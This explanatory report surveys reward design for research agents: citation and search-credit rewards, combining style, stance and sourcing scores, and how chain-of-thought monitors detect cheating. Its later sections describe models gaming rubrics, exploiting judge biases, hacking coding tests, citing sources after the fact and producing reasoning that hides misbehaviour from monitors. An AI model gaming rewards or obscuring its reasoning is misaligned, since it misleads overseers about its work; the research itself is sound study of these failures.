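DR Tulu's rubric changes during training. Before training, another model searches for material on each question and writes criteria from what it finds. At each training step, a model compares several of DR Tulu's attempts, including their search results, and writes new criteria that distinguish good attempts from bad ones. Some of these penalize behavior such as copying retrieved text word for word to raise the citation score. The system drops new criteria on which all attempts score the same and keeps those on which scores vary most. Updating the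 rubric this way raised results by up to two points compared with using only the initial criteria.

A separate citation reward goes through the finished report claim by claim. The judge rates how fully the cited text supports a claim ($r$ = 1, 0.5 or 0) and whether it is relevant to the claim ($p$ = 1 or 0). The score for the claim is

$$f = \frac{2rp}{r+p}$$

or zero if both ratings are zero. A fully supported claim scores 1, a partly supported one 0.67, and one with a useless citation 0. A claim that needs a citation but has none also scores 0. The reward for the report is then

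$$0.6\,\bar f + 0.4\,v$$

where $\bar f$ is the average over all claims and $v$ is the share of cited sources that the agent did retrieve. The second term discourages invented sources, but it is generous. A report whose citations all lead to real pages that support nothing still earns 0.4.

Reinforcement learning raised DR Tulu's citation precision (roughly, how often a citation supports its claim) from 65.3% to 90.5% on SQAv2, a benchmark of questions about scientific literature. It also raised citation recall (how fully citations support the report's claims) from 51.6% to 71.6%.

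To see how much the citation reward contributed, Shao and colleagues split a training run in two at step 650 and continued both copies to step 1,300, one with the reward and one without.

| | HealthBench | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With citation reward | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without citation reward | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

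They conclude that the rubric is responsible for most of the gains. That is a fair reading for overall quality late in training, although a difference of 0.6 between two single runs may be noise. The result for sourcing is harder to interpret, because both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps and may have retained what they learned. The rubric can also penalise poor sourcing, so the second copy was still being trained, to some extent, to cite well.

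The published comparison doesn't give citation precision or recall for the two copies, but both are among the four scores averaged to give the overall SQAv2 score. If both had dropped by ten points, the overall score would have dropped by five unless the other two scores had risen to compensate. It rose by 0.3, so a collapse in citation quality is unlikely.

Citation recall may decline more slowly. The main DR Tulu run also used the citation reward only for its first 650 steps. *DEEPRUBRIC* reports citation recall of 76.1% after 1,000 steps and 73.7% after 1,900, while Shao and colleagues report 71.6% for the finished model. Precision shows no such trend. Without a comparison run that kept the citation reward throughout, we can't tell whether removing it caused the decline in recall. The citation reward scores the finished report, so the experiment compares two versions of outcome-based reward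 and provides no evidence for or against rewarding searches.

### Criteria that come from the evidence

DeepRubric uses the same kind of reward and changes where the criteria come from. A model starts with a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and breaks it into smaller and smaller questions, each tied to passages that help answer it. It then writes both the training question and the rubric from this tree. The rubric counts for 0.5 of the reward, format for 0.2, citations for 0.2 and use of the search tools for 0.1. The search component encourages the agent to search enough but doesn't judge what the searches find. (DR Tulu's equivalent simply counts queries and gives full marks for three.)

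The near-tie with DR Tulu matters mainly because DeepRubric used far less GPU time for reinforcement learning, 750 hours compared with 9,700 for the DR Tulu checkpoint in the comparison. Part of that difference comes from hardware and from searching local documents instead of the live web, but DeepRubric also trained on about a seventh as many attempts. The finished DR Tulu scores higher, averaging 69.8 on the same three benchmarks after 27,000 hours.

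A smaller experiment by Zhu, Wei and colleagues is more informative about sourcing. They took 750 reports and replaced three to five facts in each, such as names or dates, with plausible errors. A judge using the tree-based rubrics scored the original above the corrupted version 93.9% of the time, compared with 86.8% for rubrics that a model had written from the question. Criteria tied to specific passages therefore make the reward depend partly on whether claims are true, at least where the passages are right. A citation check doesn't do this, because it only compares the claim with whatever page the model chose to cite.

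### A chain of cited facts

CaRR was designed for questions that combine several clues, like the earlier one about the Burmese ruler's father. A model first splits the question into single facts. In this example, a certain man ruled Burma from 1171 to 1174, another man was his father, and the father belonged to a certain dynasty. A fact counts only if it passes three checks:

1. The final response names the people or things involved.
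2. The text of the cited pages supports the fact.
3. Other supported facts connect it to the answer.

Suppose the agent cites pages for the ruler's dates and for the father's dynasty, but no page shows that the two men were father and son. The attempt scores one out of three because only the fact about the dynasty counts. That fact contains the answer, and no cited page connects the ruler's dates to it.

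An attempt with a wrong answer earns nothing, however good its evidence. One with a correct answer earns 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how many of its facts count compared with the best attempt in its group. In tests on a 4-billion-parameter agent, CaRR averaged 36.6 on the four search benchmarks, compared with 28.7 for a reward based on correct answers alone. When Zhang and colleagues also gave the evidence reward to wrong answers, the average fell to 27.1, because failed attempts could still receive a positive training signal. Removing the connection check lowered CaRR's average to 31.9, because agents learned to satisfy clues with people or places unrelated to the answer.

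CaRR also reversed the loss of evidence seen with outcome-only training. The larger agent cited 4.3 pages instead of 3.5, and those pages supported 6.6 of the ten or so facts instead of 5.3. However, the judge pools the text of all the cited pages, so a fact can pass even if the sentence stating it cites the wrong page. The method also needs questions that split neatly into facts, unlike a request for a neutral account of rent control. Even so, the 30-billion-parameter agent wrote better research reports after CaRR training, scoring 41.99 on DeepResearchBench compared with 39.30 after outcome-only training.

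### Credit for each search

Dr.Credit works with open-ended questions because it grades the search with the same rubric as the report. Each time the agent opens a page, a judge checks what the page adds to the evidence already collected for each criterion. The judge gives 0.5 for valuable new evidence, 0.2 for partial new support and nothing for repetition, and caps the total at 1. A search gets the credit of the pages it led to, plus 0.1 for each criterion supported by a snippet from a page the agent didn't open.

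Suppose the rubric for a rent-control report has one criterion about the supply of flats and another about tenants who already hold a lease:

| Action | New support | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the effects of rent control | Leads to both pages below, and a snippet from an unopened page mentions existing tenants | 0.7 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.8 |
| Opens a housing study | Valuable on supply, partial on existing tenants | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 |
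| Opens a news article about the same study | None | 0 |

Training compares each research turn's credit with that of the other research turns in the group of attempts to get the turn's process advantage. Training adds this to the outcome advantage of the whole attempt. If the outcome advantage is +0.58 and the wasted visit to the news article has a process advantage of −1, the visit's total is −0.42, so the agent becomes less likely to make such visits even though the report was good. The final report gets only the outcome advantage.

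This is the cleanest comparison of the four, because the version without search credit had the same starting model, data, outcome reward and number of training steps. Zhu, Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the method and measured the average score on three benchmarks. Removing the credit for searches lowered the average by 3.5 points. It fell by 2.3 points when they removed the outcome advantage from the research turns, so that only search credit guided those turns. Removing the record of earlier evidence lowered it by 3.0 points, presumably because the agent could then earn credit for finding the same thing again. With search credit, the agent's research also became shorter, and training took 15% less time despite the extra judging.

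These scores measure report quality, and the published comparison includes no separate measure of whether citations support their claims. On the benchmark that separates factual criteria from logical ones (comparison, synthesis and reasoning), the factual score rose from 52.5 to 54.0 and the logical score from 84.0 to 90.0. Rewarding the agent for finding evidence seems to have helped it put the report together more than it helped it include additional facts.

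The credit applies to every token the model wrote in that turn, including its reasoning. But the judge grades only what the search returns, so the model can't get more credit by making its reasoning sound better.

### Did the model use the page it cites?

The rewards differ in how well they would handle the three citations for the claim about landlords:

| Reward | Detects that the lease guide doesn't support the claim | Detects that the model found the study after settling on the figure |
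|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | No | No |
| Citation rewards in DR Tulu and DeepRubric | Yes | No |
| CaRR | Yes, if the figure is one of the facts the question requires | No |
| Dr.Credit's credit for searches | No | No |

The credit for searches depends on what a page contains, not on how the report uses it, so an agent could open the housing study, earn the credit, and then cite the lease guide. Dr.Credit addresses this with a citation check in its outcome reward, which has a weight of 0.15.

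The search log also doesn't show whether the model had the figure before it found the study. These agents write their reports after searching, so the study appears in the log before the claim either way. The reasoning chain might mention the figure before the search, but it can also omit a figure the model already had.

Detecting the difference takes an experiment. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, gave models a question and five passages, and asked for one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from the model's sentence into a passage it hadn't cited for that sentence, and ran the model again. In one case, a model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave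 the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still among the passages.

With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the citation moved to the altered passage for 14.0%, 9.1% and 14.8% of claims on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers. None did detectably better than the original model. R-Search, whose training also rewarded steps of the search, did 3.0 percentage points worse on the web pages and did not change significantly on the rest. The experiment could detect changes of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement.

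The agents had learned to search but could not do so during this test, and they may cite differently when they choose their own pages. Some of the moved citations also have a more innocent explanation, since the altered passage contains the words of the claim and a model that cites it may be following the instruction to answer from the passages. A citation that stays in place proves little, because a model that answers from memory can pick the best supporting page and keep citing it.

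Changing the content of the page would be a more direct test of whether the model relied on it. If the housing study's figure were changed from one in ten to one in five, a model that relied on the study should change its claim. A model that still wrote "one in ten" and cited the study would have taken the figure from somewhere else.

Khan and Bhuyan suggest using their own test as a reward. During training, a program would copy words from the model's answer into an uncited passage, run the model again, and penalise it if the citation moved. This would need no judge model, but each test would require an extra run. The reward would depend on comparing two finished answers to slightly different inputs, so it doesn't fit neatly into either rewarding searches or rewarding finished answers. They haven't trained a model this way. Their experiments always put the copied words at the end of a passage,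 so a model trained on the same setup might learn to ignore the ends of passages and otherwise choose its citations as before.

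## What would it take to control style, stance and sourcing together?

A developer would have to score each attribute separately and combine the scores so that a high score on one attribute can't make up for a failure on another. The closest study so far adjusted a model's political lean and its helpfulness largely independently, but did not try to control style or sourcing. Other studies show that models trained hard against a list of criteria learn to earn the easiest points, which can include points for reasoning that looks good.

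### Four requirements

The rent-control request asks for 300 words for a general reader, with no side taken and a source for each factual claim. To train a model for requests like this, a developer needs a separate measure for each attribute, because a single overall score can't show whether it rose because of better citations or a smoother tone. The developer then needs a rule for combining the measures into one reward, and a way to change one attribute without changing the others. For example, a model that learns to cite more shouldn't start to favour whichever side has published more studies. The tests also have to include topics absent from training, since a model could learn to write fairly about rent control and still slant its texts on zoning.

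Some choices should hold for every user, such as never inventing a source. Others depend on the request, such as whether to argue against rent control and at what length. Three methods from 2023 handle this differently. Fine-Grained RLHF uses separate reward models for several properties of a text, and training fixes the balance between them. SteerLM trains a model on texts labelled with their attributes, so users can ask for the attributes they want. Rewarded Soups trains copies of a model on different rewards and averages their weights, so a developer can choose a new mixture without training again.

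Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Constitutions to Control* that such methods usually handle only a few broad objectives. If a reward covers only a few behaviours, changing one may also change others that nobody is measuring. They therefore wrote a rubric for nearly everything a model should or shouldn't do, then adjusted a few of the rubric's weights.

### A constitution as a list of scores

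The team started from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a public document that describes how the company wants them to behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, grading notes and a quotation from the source. After several rounds of revision, the rubric had 329 items, about 60% of them on avoiding harm and being helpful. The revisions aimed at four properties:

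| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The rubric includes behaviours the developer doesn't plan to change | Accuracy and clarity, in an experiment on political lean |
| Coherence | Each item measures one behaviour | Liberal and conservative argument get separate scores |
| Monotonicity | A higher score always means more of the behaviour | Feedback that is too harsh and feedback that is too soft are two items |
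| Judgeability | The grader can score the item from what it sees | A factual answer loses nothing for lacking criticism that nobody asked for |

Coherence is especially important for stance. Scoring political balance with two items distinguishes a text that develops both cases from one that develops neither. With a single item, the two texts could get the same score.

Most of the 329 items rarely came up in the experiments. The team kept 89, consisting of those whose scores varied enough between answers and those it planned to adjust. To set the starting weights, it had the model it was about to train score several candidate answers to each prompt on all 89 items. The same model then ranked the candidates with the full constitution in its prompt. The reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is a weighted sum of its scores $\phi_i$:

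$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{89} \beta_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The team chose the weights $\beta_i$ that best predicted the rankings, assuming that the chance of picking an answer is proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward. Under this assumption, an answer whose reward is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely to come first.

A developer can read these weights and find mistakes in them. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The team could see this weight and replace it with a penalty, whereas an ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing.

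Measuring sycophancy also required comparing two answers, because a model may agree with a user for good reasons. The grader removed the user's opinion from the prompt, obtained a new answer, and checked whether the substance had changed. The team trained models with the penalty on feedback about poems and mathematical solutions. The models' ratings then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like a piece, even for arguments, which training had left out. The same check would work for rent control, where a grader could delete "I'm a landlord" from a prompt and see whether the case for controls gets stronger.

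### Changing one weight at a time

To shift political lean, Gaebler and colleagues added one term to the reward and left the rest alone:

$$\frac{\beta_{\text{lean}}}{2}\,\sigma\,(g_{\text{right}} - g_{\text{left}})$$

Here $g_{\text{right}}$ and $g_{\text{left}}$ score how fully an answer argues each side, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the original reward across the candidate answers. Each of 1,000 political questions had a fixed pool of candidates that developed the two sides to different degrees. For each value of $\beta_{\text{lean}}$, the team picked the candidate with the highest adjusted reward for each question and fine-tuned the model to imitate it. The team did this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

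As $\beta_{\text{lean}}$ rose, all three models gave more conservative answers, even on seven groups of topics that the team had kept out of training, including abortion, guns and climate. Gemma and Qwen covered at least the whole range of lean that the team found in a collection of existing models. A separate model, GPT-5.6-luna, judged the lean, so the result doesn't depend on the graders used for training.

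The team adjusted helpfulness in the same way, by adding weight to four items such as treating the user as an intelligent adult. It used requests where people had judged the more helpful of two answers to be less safe. As expected, more weight on helpfulness made the models more helpful and more harmful, and a developer could choose a point between the extremes.

When Gaebler and colleagues varied the weights on helpfulness and political lean together, changing the political lean had little effect on harmfulness. But increasing the weight on helpfulness moved some models towards liberal answers, chiefly Gemma when the lean weight was strongly conservative. The researchers expected some interaction, because judgments about harm overlap with political ones. Scores on tests of general knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable across settings, although some trained models scored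 below the originals.

Controlling lean is still not the same as achieving neutrality, because the lean term is zero whether a text argues both sides equally well or argues neither. Raising the weights on both kinds of argument would not fully solve this. If a 300-word text has room for four points' worth of argument, a one-sided text scores 4 + 0 and a balanced one 2 + 2, so a sum with equal weights rates them the same. Multiplying the two scores instead gives the one-sided text 0 and the balanced one 4.

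The training method also made the task easier than it would be in practice. Each model imitated the best of a fixed set of answers, without live reinforcement learning, so it couldn't learn a trick that none of those answers contained. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that in live training, the model's texts move further and further from those used to train a learned reward model, and the scores become less dependable. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether their weights would still work under those conditions. They also trained only one model per setting.

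### Averages, products and thresholds

A model might write two drafts of the rent-control text. Draft A reads well and treats both sides fairly, but few of its citations support its claims. Draft B is decent in every respect.

| | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Balance | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Sourcing | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Average | **0.733** | 0.700 |
| Product | 0.200 | **0.343** |

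A has the higher average because its perfect style and balance make up for its bad citations, but B has the higher product because A's poor sourcing shrinks the value of its other scores. Phan and colleagues multiplied balance by substance for the same reason.

Multiplying the scores can also slow learning. If the citations fail completely in every draft, every product is zero, and under group-relative training the model learns nothing about style or balance from that prompt. The developer could avoid this by first training the model to imitate well-sourced texts, or by giving partial credit so that scores rarely reach zero.

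In this example, giving sourcing any weight above 0.375 in the average, and splitting the rest equally, would put B ahead. But changing weights often has less effect than developers intend, according to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems correctly within 4,000 tokens. Keeping the text short was much easier than getting the answer right, so the model optimized for length first. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often it exceeded the limit.

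Liu and colleagues set the priority more effectively with a threshold, giving the length reward only when the answer was correct. On the AIME competition problems, accuracy under ordinary group-relative training rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 2.1% to 29.2%. With the team's own training method, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. In the rent-control text, length and format are probably easier than sourcing, so a developer could count the length and format scores only for drafts with adequate citations, though some more drafts would probably run past 300 words.

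The algorithm also loses information when it rescales the difference between drafts' rewards. Suppose the model writes two drafts, and the reward adds one point for length and one for sourcing. If one draft earns nothing, the other gets the same advantage whether it earns one point or both. Liu and colleagues' own method compares the drafts on each requirement separately and then adds the results, so a draft that earns both points gets twice the advantage of one that earns a single point. This feedback is more precise, but because the method still adds the results, a high score on one attribute can compensate for a low score on another.

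### Adding points for reasoning

Now suppose the developer also grades the reasoning chain. Draft A's chain lists the best arguments on both sides and promises to check every source, so it scores 1. Draft B's chain is a few terse notes and scores 0. The developer gives the product a weight of 0.8 and the reasoning a weight of 0.2:

| Rule | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the text scores | 0.200 | **0.343** |
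| 0.8 × product + 0.2 × reasoning | **0.360** | 0.274 |
| The same, but reasoning counts only if sourcing is at least 0.5 | 0.160 | **0.274** |

A wins again under the second rule, though neither text has changed. Its reasoning adds 0.2 to its reward, more than the 0.16 from its text. Multiplying the scores had prevented good scores from making up for bad citations, but a separate bonus for reasoning lets them do so again. Training would then reinforce both promising to check sources and citing them badly.

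The threshold fixes the problem for drafts that fail on sourcing. Among drafts that pass, the model still gets a higher reward for making its reasoning look good. A draft that scores 0.7 on every attribute and has an impressive reasoning chain gets 0.474, while one that scores 0.8 on every attribute but has terse notes gets 0.410. The conditional process reward in *R²-Write* has the same weakness.

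*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a threshold of this kind for programming. A learned model scores the reasoning, but the score counts only if the program passes all its tests. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved an average of 58.5% of problems across several benchmarks, compared with 54.9% with rewards only for format and passing the tests. The reasoning score also lets the model keep learning when every attempt passes. Fan and colleagues warn that adding the score to the reward without a threshold would let the model raise it without writing better code. Their threshold is hard to fool because it depends on running the program. For the rent-control text, a judge model would decide whether a draft passes, so the model being trained could learn to fool the threshold as well.

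*SAIL-RL* (2025) trains models that handle images and text. In its reward, 90% is the product of three scores: one for deciding correctly whether to think at length, one for the quality of the thinking, and one for the answer. The remaining 10% is for format. Because the scores are multiplied, a lucky guess earns little. But in the rent-control example, multiplying by the reasoning score would leave A at 0.200 and cut B to zero. A grader that marks down terse notes could therefore deny a good text its reward.

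Crude measures of reasoning are especially easy to exploit. *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (2026) describes a "thinking quality" reward for medical questions that gave half its score for reasoning longer than 20 characters, 30% for words such as "first" and "therefore", and 20% for numbered lists. The reward made answers more readable at first but often led to reward hacking. A judge model would be harder to satisfy than these checks, but it too can only grade how the written reasoning looks.

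### How models game a rubric

Most rubrics are long lists of things a text should contain, and this shapes what models learn from them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a strong judge. Three leading models then compared its answers with those of the original model. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

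On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness. Criteria that reward the presence of something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble.

Weaker judges add errors of their own. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly earned medical credit that all three leading models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error was to approve a criterion with several parts when the answer met only one part. For example, a rent-control rubric might require the effects on tenants and landlords, and the judge might give full credit to a draft that covers only tenants.

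The way a reward adds up its criteria is part of the problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics under several reward rules. Coverage measures how well the answers meet criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness measures how well they meet separate, physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user.

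| Rule for combining the criteria | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Under the weighted sum, the trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. One of them mentioned calling an ambulance only after 2,165 characters. Edits to the untrained model's answers show why: naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

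*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the damage to summing the criteria, whereas Mahmoud and colleagues blame what the rubrics leave out. Both explanations probably hold. Grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the summing clearly matters. But no rule came close to matching the untrained model, which suggests that the criteria still left out much of what the physicians wanted. One overall score did as well as strict grouping, so these results suggest that rewarding each small criterion separately is a bad rule, but they don't show that multiplying is the best one.

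The results for writing tasks are more encouraging. The same kind of weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16.0 points, and two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model's texts. The paper doesn't settle why, but suggests that models may work new material into a piece of writing instead of tacking it on. The medical results may therefore overstate the risk for style. They are more worrying for a sourced explainer, which, like medical advice, has to get facts right and can seem thorough just by mentioning many things.

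Gaming also gets worse as training continues. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, had the training judge and a stronger judge grade a model every 20 steps. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. The training judge's score kept rising to 72%, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists.

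To fix this, the team leaves out a random part of the rubric at each step, using the same remaining criteria for every attempt at a prompt. A trick that satisfies one criterion is then no longer reliably rewarded. With about half the criteria left out, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.4% on scientific questions late in training, compared with 50.4% under the full rubric. The medical gain was smaller, from 28.2% to 30.1%. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between attempts lowered the medical result to 27.0%. The team suspects that this focuses training on the criteria the model is already learning to game.

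Yang and colleagues also break the scientific results down by type of criterion. At step 600, the stronger judge marked fewer than 1% of the citation criteria as met in every run they break down this way. The largest model still met around half of the full rubric. This is draft A in practice, because the total score doesn't show that the sourcing has failed. If random omission removes every sourcing criterion, a draft with false citations can also win, so a developer would want to keep the sourcing threshold in place at all times.

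A judge's bias toward a style can do similar damage. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave a judge one known bias at a time by adding a bonus for specific words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a particular format. In training on instruction-following, the model began to exploit the bonus for specific words around step 116, for the format around step 301 and for self-praise around step 478. It never picked up the blessing phrases. The model soonest exploited the biases toward features that already tended to appear in good answers. On a separate writing benchmark, the models that had exploited a bias scored 3.9 or 4.0, compared with 4.4 after training without the bonus.

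That pattern is a problem for a combined reward. Phrases such as "according to a 2019 study" are common in well-sourced texts, so if the judge favors them, the model will probably discover this early. *RubricArmor* repairs defects in rubrics before training starts, which could remove some of these weaknesses and can be combined with measures such as random omission during training. It can't help much with a preference that comes from the judge rather than the rubric's wording.

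### Which scores belong to steps

For the rent-control request, only sourcing has a strong claim to a reward for individual steps.

| Attribute | Main score | Possible reward for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | A program's check of the finished text | None needed |
| Tone and register | A judge's score for the finished text | A small penalty for stock phrases or unexplained terms |
| Stance | Comparison of answers to mirrored prompts, or to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed | A penalty for loaded words |
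| Sourcing | A check that every claim has a citation that supports it | Credit for searches that find new evidence |

Credit for searches should go only to the search turns, as in Dr.Credit, so that it can't make up for weak citations in the finished text. It is less clear whether this credit should also depend on a good final result. CaRR did much worse when attempts with wrong answers could earn its evidence reward, which suggests rewarding evidence only when the answer is correct. But Dr.Credit worked even though its searches earn credit when the report turns out badly. The tasks may explain the difference, since a report can be partly good, unlike a one-word answer.

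Paired scoring for stance is harder to fit into training because group-relative methods compare only answers to the same prompt. A trainer could sample drafts for both versions of a request and score each draft by comparing it with drafts for the other version. This would roughly double the text to generate and grade. The two slanted reference texts that Phan and colleagues used are a substitute that requires less computation.

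Penalties for single words need the most caution, because a model can avoid loaded words and still keep the slant. The penalty would then improve only the most visible part of stance, so developers should keep it small and judge its effect by the paired scores on topics outside the training set.

None of the four attributes clearly needs a score for the reasoning chain. Stance has the strongest case for one, but nobody has shown that scoring the reasoning produces fairer texts. If a developer does score it, requiring the finished text to meet a threshold limits how much a high reasoning score can make up for bad writing, but it doesn't keep the reasoning honest.

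## Does rewarding the reasoning chain make it more transparent?

Rewarding a reasoning chain for looking honest tends to make it less transparent. In the two clearest cases, the reasoning showed fewer signs of cheating, but much of the cheating continued. Weaker or narrower pressure on the reasoning has done little measurable harm so far. Researchers know much less about how transparency is affected by rewarding correct steps, the kind of process supervision that began in mathematics.

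### Readable, faithful and monitorable

People who call a reasoning chain transparent may mean that it is readable, faithful or monitorable. A chain is readable if a person or a judge model can follow it, faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to predict a particular property of the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated.

Suppose a user who mentions owning several flats asks for a neutral account of rent control. The model's reasoning sets out the arguments on both sides in clear English, but the answer gives the landlords' case twice the space because the user mentioned the flats. If the chain never mentions that influence, it is readable but not faithful. A monitor (a judge model that looks for signs of a given behaviour) would have little chance of detecting this slant from the chain. The same chain might still show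 clearly whether the model looked up its figures or remembered them.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a study from OpenAI, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) say that complete faithfulness is probably impossible because only the full set of activations contains the whole computation. They add that nobody knows how to determine a model's true reasoning and compare the chain with it. They therefore use a narrower definition, in which a chain is faithful with respect to a property if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. The monitor also has to be able to read the chain. If the chain is in French and the monitor can read only English, the monitor fails even though the information is there.

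If a monitor predicts the property accurately from the chain, the chain is both readable and faithful in this narrow sense. A failed prediction is harder to interpret, because a better monitor might have succeeded. Readability can also improve without faithfulness improving. For example, DeepSeek's language reward made R1's chains easier to read but did not reward the model for disclosing more in them.

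### How to score monitorability

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, also from OpenAI, measure monitorability by multiplying two rates:

$$\text{score} = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}$$

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving attempts that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of innocent attempts that it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 90% of misbehaving attempts and leaves 80% of innocent ones unflagged scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every attempt scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flags at random half the time scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

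The team chose this score because training changes how often a model misbehaves, and more familiar measures change with that rate. If the monitor that scores 0.72 checks 1,000 attempts and 500 of them are hacks, its F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate) is 0.86. If only 50 are hacks, F1 falls to 0.32, but the product stays at 0.72 because the monitor is just as good at telling hacks from honest work.

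To compute the score, researchers need evidence of what the model did that doesn't come from its reasoning. Guan and colleagues use three kinds of test. In one, the model gets an impossible programming task, so it must have cheated if the tests pass. In another, every known solution to a problem uses one of a few theorems, and the monitor has to find one of them in the reasoning behind a correct answer. The third kind adds something to the prompt, such as a hint, and measures how the answers change.

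The hint tests need an adjusted true positive rate, because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. If a model picks option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one, the hint must account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the D answers. A monitor that flags at least 71% of the D answers gets a true positive rate of 1. A monitor that flags half of the D answers gets 0.5 / 0.71, or about 0.7.

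The score depends on both the model and the monitor. It can rise because the reasoning became more informative or because a better monitor was used, so comparisons over time make sense only if the monitor stays the same.

### How well models control their own reasoning

A model that could control the wording of its reasoning could also keep evidence out of it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tests this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase, avoid certain keywords or add a given word to every sentence.

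The 13 models tested complied in only 0.1% to 15.4% of their reasoning chains, but they controlled their answers far better. Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking an instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models complied somewhat more, and models complied less when they reasoned for longer. One small open model's compliance fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance only slightly.

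OpenAI calls this good news because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase may also be unable to keep a plan to cheat out of it. The inference is reasonable but uncertain, since leaving out a topic is a different skill from changing the typography, and OpenAI accepts that its tasks may overestimate or underestimate the control that matters. Training can also change a model's reasoning even if the model can't follow instructions about it. If a reward penalises certain thoughts, the updates make the model less likely to write them. OpenAI also warns that direct pressure on the chain could still make it harder to monitor.

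Control also varies between developers. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of brief LessWrong posts, Cheng (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. Training on style can also increase control. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on mathematical reasoning rewritten in the voices of various characters. Even without an instruction to hide anything, the fine-tuned model had an average monitorability score of 0.68, compared with 0.94 for the original.

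### Rewarding reasoning that looks clean

Baker and colleagues first measured how much reading a model's reasoning helps a monitor detect cheating. While OpenAI was training a new reasoning model on programming tasks, the model found two ways to pass the tests without doing the work and soon used them in nearly every training environment. Simple text searches could identify both afterwards, so the team could count the cases reliably and compare that count with what the monitors flagged.

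| What the monitor read | Caught, first hack | Caught, second hack | Caught, both together | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flagged attempts that contained one of the two hacks. The monitors checked for any kind of misbehaviour, so some of the other flags may also have been correct. Both monitors were GPT-4o, which is weaker at programming than the model being monitored. This is encouraging for supervising advanced models with older, more trusted ones.

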